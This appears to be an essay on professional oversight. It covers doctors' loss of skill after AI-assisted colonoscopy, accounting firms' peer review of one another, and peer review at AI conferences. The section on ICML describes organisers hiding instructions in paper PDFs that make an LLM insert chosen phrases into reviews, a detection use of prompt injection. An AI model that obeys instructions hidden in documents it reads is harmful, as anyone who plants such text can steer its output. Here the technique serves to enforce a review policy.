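In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now examine the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

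Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who use AI in colonoscopies perform when it is off. The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which it was on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to let the doctors get used to the system.

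| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it fell at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found eight cancers after AI arrived, compared with six before. The extra growths missed therefore seem to have been mostly smaller ones, though advanced ones are so rare that a moderate change could have gone undetected.

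The study has no control group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the workload, could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

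The third column of the table gives this explanation some support. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, by contrast, AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. This pattern could result from something that lowered detection for everyone in the second period, or from a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

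The study also has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* can strongly affect detection. She adds that the starting rates were low compared with an American target of 35 per cent. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that unusually good results there may have returned to normal.

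If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors had decades of experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to having help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI to look for polyps. If that is the reason, the doctors would have lost a habit of attention, which might return much faster than a forgotten skill.

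### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

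| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The result for the experienced doctors is precise enough to make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller loss remains possible.

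The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once AI is withdrawn. The Norwegian study also excluded the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. Its final phase came on average about two years after the less experienced doctors joined, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of these doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase.

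The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one because its doctors, too, worked with and without AI over the same period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it between 2021 and 2023. The centre's 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) did not get worse at unaided detection. Those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the centre may have paid unusual attention to detection because it was taking part in a study of it.

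*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out a more troubling pattern in the same data. Doctors found significantly fewer large adenomas when they used AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high among patients examined without it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the study did not assign patients at random, so those more likely to have cancer may have happened to go to the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate would be a misleading measure of skill, because a doctor could raise it by finding more tiny growths while missing dangerous ones.

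*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and diagnosis up to August 2026 and treated the Polish finding as a signal to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right. The best test would be a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or never use it, then compared how well both groups worked unaided.

### What the existing checks would miss

The three national systems would probably have missed the Polish decline, even if it was real and lasting. An Australian doctor who did every colonoscopy with AI would meet the minimum hours, because assisted work counts as practice. A British doctor's colleagues could not know about adenomas that nobody saw. The American examination tests knowledge, and a doctor who passes it may still overlook an adenoma on a screen.

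Endoscopy is unusual in having a measure of its own. Zhou's hospital, for example, tracks each doctor's detection rate and helps those with low rates to improve. But an overall rate can hide a loss if it combines assisted and unaided work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor used to find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients, and now finds them in 36 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without it. If she uses AI for 80 per cent of her colonoscopies, her overall rate is

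0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 22 = 33.2 per cent

so she appears to have improved by 5 points while her unaided performance has fallen by 6. This level of use is realistic. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 doctors in American veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters of whom said they used AI in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies.

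Reporting the two rates separately would help, but it would take a long time to identify an individual doctor whose unaided detection rate had fallen. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could combine the figures for all its doctors, which would reveal a general decline but not which doctors' rates had fallen. It could also show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies, in which the adenomas were already known, and count how many each doctor found without AI. This would take far fewer cases because every doctor would see the same patients, but doctors who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

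### What medical bodies and hospitals are doing

Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in a survey of American health workers said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Mori told Lenharo there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Specialist societies have started to recommend ways to maintain clinicians' skills as they use AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) calls for doctors to be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI and for hospitals to keep monitoring their performance afterwards. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends periodic "AI-off"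 practice and raises concerns about "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to manage without it. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an editorial from the field's world federation which argues that training should preserve people's ability to scan and interpret images unaided. It acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of sonographers losing skill.

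The Polish study casts some doubt on AI-off practice, since its doctors regularly had AI-off days and their unaided detection still fell. If a lapse in attention caused the decline, more such days might not prevent it. They would still be useful for measurement, because a hospital that never switches the software off has no unaided results to examine. They may also help trainees more than experienced doctors, because trainees are still acquiring the skill. Patients seen on those days go without any benefit the AI provides, which is a reason to use recordings or simulators where these are good enough.

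Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference that clinicians are already uncomfortable when AI is unavailable, and that hospitals need to decide which skills to keep.

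Not everyone thinks these skills need protecting. At the same conference, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on an August 2026 opinion article in *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, which argues that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and that keeping a human involved may make care worse. The *JAMA* article treats doctors' loss of skill as a further reason to prepare for AI that works on its own. The American Medical Association takes the opposite view in a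 framework published the same week, which describes clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of a physician.

Chehade's example shows that a skill can safely disappear once something else handles the emergencies that required it. This has only partly happened in colonoscopy. The software can mark a growth that appears on the screen, but both it and the doctor will miss one that stays out of view, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel, steer the camera and look behind the folds.

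## Accounting firms reviewing one another

From the late 1970s until 2003, American accounting firms that audited listed companies checked one another's work. Investors can't easily tell whether an auditor is good at finding errors in a company's accounts, and the profession argued that other auditors were the best judges. Clients learned something useful about small firms from these reviews, but reviews of the largest firms had much less credibility. Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, and Congress then gave a public board the job of inspecting listed companies' auditors.

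### How the reviews worked

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, set up the programme in 1977, after accounting scandals led Congress to consider regulating auditors itself. It also created a five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms' dues, to watch over the programme. According to the Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms belonged by then, and they audited some 17,000 listed companies.

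Each firm had a review every three years. A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a team or go through an association of accounting firms, but most chose another firm to review them. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that firms had chosen another firm in 914 of the 1,001 reviews they studied. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other.

Reviewers mainly judged a firm's quality controls, such as how it trained staff, assigned them to audits and checked their work. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the auditors' records of what they examined. They did not repeat the audits, so critics argued that a firm could hide poor work by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff.

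The reviewers then gave an opinion, which the AICPA published. An unmodified opinion was a pass, although it might list significant weaknesses. A modified opinion meant serious weaknesses, and an adverse opinion meant very serious ones. In one adverse case, five of the six audits examined were substandard.

A committee of accountants read every report and could demand improvements. Between 1978 and mid-2001 it ordered closer oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times, and had a reviewer or committee member track a firm's progress 251 times. It used more intrusive measures less often, making firms hire an outside consultant 137 times, for example to check financial statements before they went out, and bringing forward the next review 55 times. The last resort was expulsion. In December 2001 a panel voted to expel a firm that had received an adverse opinion in 1999 and had not carried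 out the remedies it agreed to. These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, though the vote to expel came about two years after the review.

### Whether clients paid attention

Hilary and Lennox tested whether the opinions were informative. For each of the 1,001 reviews, issued between 1997 and 2003, they counted the listed companies that moved to or from the reviewed firm in the following year.

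| Opinion | Firms | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | 60 | 29 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | 71 | 70 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | 2 | 12 | −6.8% |

The opinions had no link with firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before they came out, which suggests that clients were not already leaving the worst firms because they knew about the problems. Clients also responded to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, and not to those visible in published accounts, although Hilary and Lennox had to judge which were which. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, had pursued over misleading accounts, but the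 SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

This is good evidence that the reviews worked for small firms. The median firm had 25 staff and one listed client. Only seven of the firms were national, which is too few to show how clients of the largest auditors responded. Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because the Enron scandal was already breaking when its review ended.

It is less clear whether a good opinion meant good audits. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) describes two studies with differing results. One used an insurer's records and found that firms with bad opinions tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. The other found no link between peer review reports and the quality of clients' reported earnings.

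### Reasons to be lenient

Reviewers found at least one significant weakness at 55 per cent of the firms but gave only 4 per cent a modified or adverse opinion. The Public Oversight Board acknowledged that many people summed up the system as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

A firm that disliked its reviewer could hire a different one next time. Lennox and Pittman examined 907 pairs of consecutive reviews. Of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 (69 per cent) changed reviewer, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. They found only weak evidence that switching led to a better opinion, but a reviewer who wanted repeat business would still have had a reason to be lenient.

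Competition seems to have made reviewers stricter. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers reported more problems when they competed with the firm under review, and that teams appointed by the AICPA were also stricter. But a small firm could avoid both competitors and AICPA teams by hiring a reviewer from another part of the country.

The five largest firms, the Big Five, had little choice but to review one another, since few other firms could have done the job. The ban on reciprocal reviews still let them review one another in a ring, so each had some reason not to set a harsh example. *SEC cut accounting report* (CNN/Money, January 2002) relayed a Wall Street Journal story about an abandoned report in which SEC staff apparently concluded that the final assessments of Big Five firms often ignored major mistakes.

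Besides leniency, the standards themselves were a possible cause. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, cites an expert panel that thought the profession's quality control standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could meet them, in which case even a strict reviewer would have had to pass it.

### Deloitte's review of Andersen

The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in 1998 and again in 2001, when it examined 240 audits, and reported no problems either time. Less than a week before the 2001 review's closing meeting, Enron announced that it would correct four years of accounts that Andersen had approved. Deloitte extended its review to other audits by the Houston office responsible for Enron, and to Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved.

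Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it an unmodified opinion. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which clients' managers confirm what they have told the auditor. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. By the end of August 2002 it had stopped auditing listed companies.

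The evidence doesn't settle whether this was one large firm protecting another, though it looks that way. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result. An unmodified opinion also gave no assurance about any single audit. In the same round, Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a national firm outside the Big Five, because some practices McGladrey had recently acquired had not checked their audits thoroughly enough.

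The rules were a bigger problem. Reviewers normally had to leave out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they missed the cases most likely to reveal incompetence. Deloitte never examined the Enron audits for this reason. A separate committee considered the lawsuits, but it did not interview the auditors accused of failing and only occasionally read their working papers. The profession's ethics investigators generally waited two to three years for these lawsuits to finish, because they had no legal power to keep their files confidential.

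### Inspection by a public board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which began inspecting firms in 2004. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Peer review continues but mainly covers audits of private companies.

| | Peer review of listed companies' auditors | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Practising auditors, usually from a firm chosen by the one under review | The PCAOB's own staff |
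| Who pays | The reviewed firm | Mainly listed companies, through a compulsory fee |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, and every three years for others |
| What the public sees | An overall opinion and the weaknesses found | Faults in individual audits, but criticisms of quality control only if the firm fails to fix them within a year |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the AICPA's section | Fines and a ban on auditing listed companies |

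The move from peer review to PCAOB inspection gained independence but lost some expertise. Peer reviewers were working auditors with current knowledge of clients' industries, while PCAOB inspectors have left practice, though they averaged 12 years in it when the board started. The board apparently used past peer review opinions to choose the worst firms for its early inspections. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with none of those it inspected in 2006 or 2007. Firms with such opinions were also the most likely to leave peer review once the PCAOB had taken over.

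Clients seem to have learned less from the PCAOB's new reports than from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 of the new reports and found no statistically significant link between the number of faults reported at a firm and the clients it later gained or lost. They attribute this to the PCAOB leaving out what clients had found most useful in peer reviews, the overall rating and the weaknesses in quality control.

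That does not mean audits got worse, because a firm may improve after criticism that its clients never hear about. The study that found no link between peer reviews and clients' earnings quality did find one for PCAOB reports that identified breaches of accounting rules. In a separate sample of 316 reports on small firms, 22 inspections had led a client to correct its accounts. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) provided a better comparison by studying foreign auditors of companies listed in America, including auditors in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection reported more problems at their clients, and those clients manipulated their earnings less.

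Auditors can also cheat a public inspector. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of planned inspections to revise their working papers. Some of its auditors had lowered the pass mark on internal training tests, and a few passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The board survived with less money. Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about an eighth below the 2025 budget of roughly $400 million.

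The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June 2026 to revamp both its inspections and a new standard on firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The standard, which the board had already postponed by a year, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). It requires firms to evaluate their own controls every year, so part of the checking moves back inside the firm. The board has also created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

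The latest inspection reports on the six largest audit firms show better results (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Inspectors may be finding fewer faults because audits have improved or because they are looking less closely, and the reports alone don't show which. In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which may reduce investors' influence (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

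### Why peer review lost its authority

Auditors had less to fear from one another's failures than Valencia's farmers or the nuclear companies in INPO did. Listed companies must have an audit by law, so a scandal does not reduce demand for auditors. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire its competitors. The surviving firms lost the right to regulate themselves, but that was a remote prospect for a firm deciding how severely to criticise another.

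It was easier to stop firms from choosing their own reviewers. In its final report, the Public Oversight Board proposed that a new public-interest body select and pay the firms that reviewed smaller auditors, and review the largest auditors with its own staff. This would have kept practising experts involved. The PCAOB instead uses its own inspectors for auditors of all sizes.

The AICPA published its opinions, but this was not enough to save the system, while INPO's inspections have lasted even though it keeps its grades secret. Whether the people who receive the findings can act on them seems to matter more than whether the findings are public. Clients of small firms could change auditors, and some did, but investors, who lose the most from a bad audit, seldom choose the auditor.

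The penalties were also limited. GAO points out that the profession's bodies could not compel testimony and could take away only the benefits of membership, while state boards controlled licences. The Public Oversight Board itself depended on the firms it oversaw. In May 2000 the AICPA's section refused to fund special reviews that the SEC had requested into whether auditors were independent of their clients. The AICPA also rejected a proposal to make the board, rather than the reviewed firm, the reviewers' main client. In January 2002 the board's members voted to disband after concluding that they could no longer oversee the profession adequately.

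## Peer review at AI research conferences

Accounting firms usually chose and paid their reviewers, but researchers who submit a paper to an AI conference usually do neither. The conference assigns the paper to several other researchers, who read it without pay and advise on whether to accept it. These volunteers are now under visible strain because AI has made papers much easier to produce. AI can also write reviews, and the conferences are still deciding how much of that to allow.

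### Reviewers' hours

Three leading AI research conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). At each, several reviewers report on a paper. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, then weighs the reports and recommends a decision.

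Reviewing uses up hours, although it maintains skill, so reviewers' hours fit Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource closely. Almost anyone may submit a paper, and an hour spent on one paper is lost to all the others. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews that year and that the conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is about 14 reviews for each accepted paper. An author who sends in one more weak paper gains another chance of acceptance, while other people do the reading. Many of those people are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

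In some ways this pool should be easier to govern than a fishery. Authors and reviewers are largely the same people, so a conference can ask authors to contribute as many reviewing hours as they use, and can reject the papers of those who don't. It can also count the papers each person submits and the reviews each person writes, though it can't measure how carefully they read.

### Growth in submissions

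Gan and Gan compiled the figures for 2024 and 2025 in the table below. The 2026 figures do not include area chairs.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 0.8 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.6 | 823 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 | – | – |
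| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1.1 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | about 17,000 | 1.4 | – | – |

Submissions to ICLR rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled because ICLR began requiring authors to review in 2025. The requirement did not cover area chairs, whose number grew by only 31.9 per cent, so each had more papers to handle. In 2026 submissions rose by another 68 per cent, while the number of reviewers fell slightly. That fall may not be real, because the 2025 figure counts people on the reviewer list and the 2026 figure counts people who wrote reviews. Requiring authors to review seems to have produced one large increase in reviewers, with no further growth in 2026.

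The next conference, ICLR 2027, received about 60,000 submissions, according to a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026). This unofficial figure is about three times the number for 2026. If each paper got four reviews and each reviewer wrote as many as in 2026, the conference would need about 57,000 reviewers. To keep the 2025 ratio of papers to area chairs, it would need more than 4,200 area chairs, five times as many as in 2025.

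Area chairs are harder to recruit because the job takes experience. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that the conference had to accept more self-nominated candidates, and so had more first-time area chairs. Area chairs also take on extra work when the review process is disrupted. Midway through reviewing for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles reviews, and published the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers reset the scores, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to judge how each discussion would have ended.

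NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* calls area chairs "in many senses, the most essential people" in choosing the programme. In a 2026 pilot, the organisers ask area chairs to write a first assessment before authors respond to the reviews. This may help authors answer the right criticisms, but it gives more work to area chairs, who are the hardest people to replace.

### Repaying reviews

For 2027, ICLR requires at least one author of every submission to be registered to review three or more papers. That author must have published at a recognised conference or journal. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. ICML has a similar system, in which each paper has a nominated "reciprocal reviewer" and anyone with four or more papers must help run the review process.

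Requiring authors to review follows Ostrom's principle that benefits should match contributions, but only loosely. At about four reviews per paper, someone who submits three papers uses 12 reviews and someone who submits 20 uses 80, yet both owe the same minimum of six. Co-authors may make up some of the difference.

Newcomers also use reviews but can't review in return. ICLR found that about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no author among its reviewers or organisers. It rejected a quarter of these without full review. The remaining 2,900 or so would have used nearly 12,000 reviews, and they were accepted at about half the rate of other papers. The organisers added that many were excellent, and a field that refused papers from newcomers would soon run out of reviewers.

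ICLR therefore limited submissions that have no qualified reviewer instead of banning them. In 2027 each author may appear on only one such submission, and on no more than 20 submissions in total. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. The limit of 20 will save little reviewing by itself, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded that number in 2026. Its main purpose is to stop established researchers from lending their names to hundreds of newcomers' papers. The organisers accept that the rules may still encourage such "gift authorships" on a smaller scale.

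In 2026, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence instead charged $100 for each paper, waived the fee if none of the authors had another submission, and set the money aside to support reviewers. Unlike a limit of 20 papers, a fee makes authors think about even a second or third submission. But $100 matters much less to a company laboratory than to a student in a poor country.

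ICML has tried to stop authors from dividing one piece of work into many papers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) says that authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions, so that reviewers can see how much each one adds.

### Penalties for reviewers

A duty to review achieves little if people can fulfil it with a short, careless review, so the conferences have also introduced penalties, which vary widely in severity.

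NeurIPS can withhold the reviews of an author's paper until the author finishes their assigned reviews. It also rejects papers by grossly negligent reviewers, which it did 11 times in 2025, when it had more than 20,000 reviewers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of a reviewer's submissions if the reviewer misses deadlines or writes poor reviews.

ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their reviews as poor. This protects authors, but someone who finds reviewing a chore may not mind being removed, and the remaining reviewers have more to do. The penalty is stronger if people must review in order to submit papers.

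ICML also gives the best quarter of its reviewers free registration for the conference. This gives reviewers who already meet the minimum a reason to do better, whereas most of these rules punish those who fall below it.

### ICML's hidden instructions

ICML made the largest recent use of these penalties in March 2026. It had two policies on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Policy A banned reviewers from using them, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that authors who insisted on Policy A for their papers had to be willing to follow it when reviewing. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

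To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission for an LLM to put two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not see them. In tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80 per cent of the time. The organisers chose each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every review that contained the phrases.

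*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reciprocal reviewers for papers they had submitted, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers. It also deleted the offending reviews. For 51 reviewers, the method flagged more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the pool.

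The organisers put the probability that their detection method would wrongly flag even one review at 0.0001. But it missed anyone who rewrote the LLM's text or found the hidden instructions, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers expected to catch only the most careless copying. ICML also used a technique that it penalises authors for using, since it forbids them to hide instructions to LLMs in their papers.

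Ostrom would probably have questioned the size of the first penalty. A reviewer and their co-authors could lose a paper that represented months of work over one flagged review. The 108 offenders who weren't reciprocal reviewers for an active submission lost no paper under this rule. The penalty therefore depended more on what a reviewer had submitted than on how many reviews they had handed to an LLM. In the penalty's favour, every offender had explicitly agreed to the ban, and some wrote to the organisers afterwards to accept responsibility.

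A reviewer at the conference made a different objection in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*. He would remove people for repeatedly writing bad reviews, with or without an LLM, and not for using one. ICML's organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews they deleted, so some may have been good. But a ban on LLMs is easier to enforce fairly than a ban on bad reviewing, because area chairs would have to judge the quality of each review individually.

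According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, by an area chair who had one of the rejected papers, area chairs did not know which policy applied to each paper, which also left them poorly placed to help enforce the ban. The penalties used up reviewing time as well, since some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews and area chairs may have had to find replacements for the reviews that ICML deleted.

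ICLR had taken a milder approach a few months earlier. It ran two AI-text detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had identified as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were any good. This avoids punishing a sound review, but adds to the area chairs' work.

### More reviewers or better reviews

Compulsory reviewing clearly increased the number of reviewers, at least at first. There is no comparable evidence that it improved reviews, and some reason to think it made them worse. NeurIPS warned that larger-scale recruiting makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. It also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

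Other changes make the effect of compulsory reviewing hard to isolate. NeurIPS, for instance, now relies less on reviewers' requests for particular papers, because some people had used these requests to review their friends' papers. It relies more on matching software, which probably sends some papers to the wrong reviewers. Since area chairs already identify poor reviews, a conference could test the effect better by comparing volunteers' reviews with those of similarly experienced people who were required to review than by counting reviewers.

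### Trials of AI help

ICML also ran a randomised trial of its two policies. Dudík (2026), one of its organisers, reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

This does not show that LLMs have no effect on reviewing, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under Policy B admitted at least one use that it did not allow. If the 22.5 per cent figure holds for everyone under the ban, ICML could have caught all the offenders only if the ban covered about 2,250 of its 17,000 reviewers. It probably covered more, which would mean that some offenders went undetected, though some of their uses may have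 been minor. The trial does suggest that the ban, which led to the rejection of 497 papers, did little to change which of the other papers were accepted.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to observe more of what reviewers do. It randomly assigned each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, an LLM with little guidance, or an LLM with structured guidance. The LLM is built into the reviewing website, which records every exchange, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. A reviewer in the no-AI condition could still open a chatbot in another window.

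In 2025, ICLR tested a narrower kind of help, an AI tool that read finished reviews and privately suggested how to fix vague or mistaken comments. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) found that 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The tool left the first judgment to the reviewer, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* has a similar aim. Reviewers who use an LLM must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves, and can have their own papers rejected if an LLM wrote that assessment.

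AI can also check papers before they reach reviewers, who then don't have to spend time on errors that authors have already fixed. Google has offered authors at several conferences free feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report that among ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey, 35.4 per cent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The figure is self-reported, and Google staff co-wrote the announcement.

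More radically, conferences may come to need far fewer human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts and judged unusually good by journal editors and authors. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. On 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while at a cardiology journal two editors preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

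Conferences have begun to use AI reviews alongside human ones. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026. AISTATS, a statistics and AI conference, has scheduled an AI review for every author in 2027, according to its *Call for Papers*.

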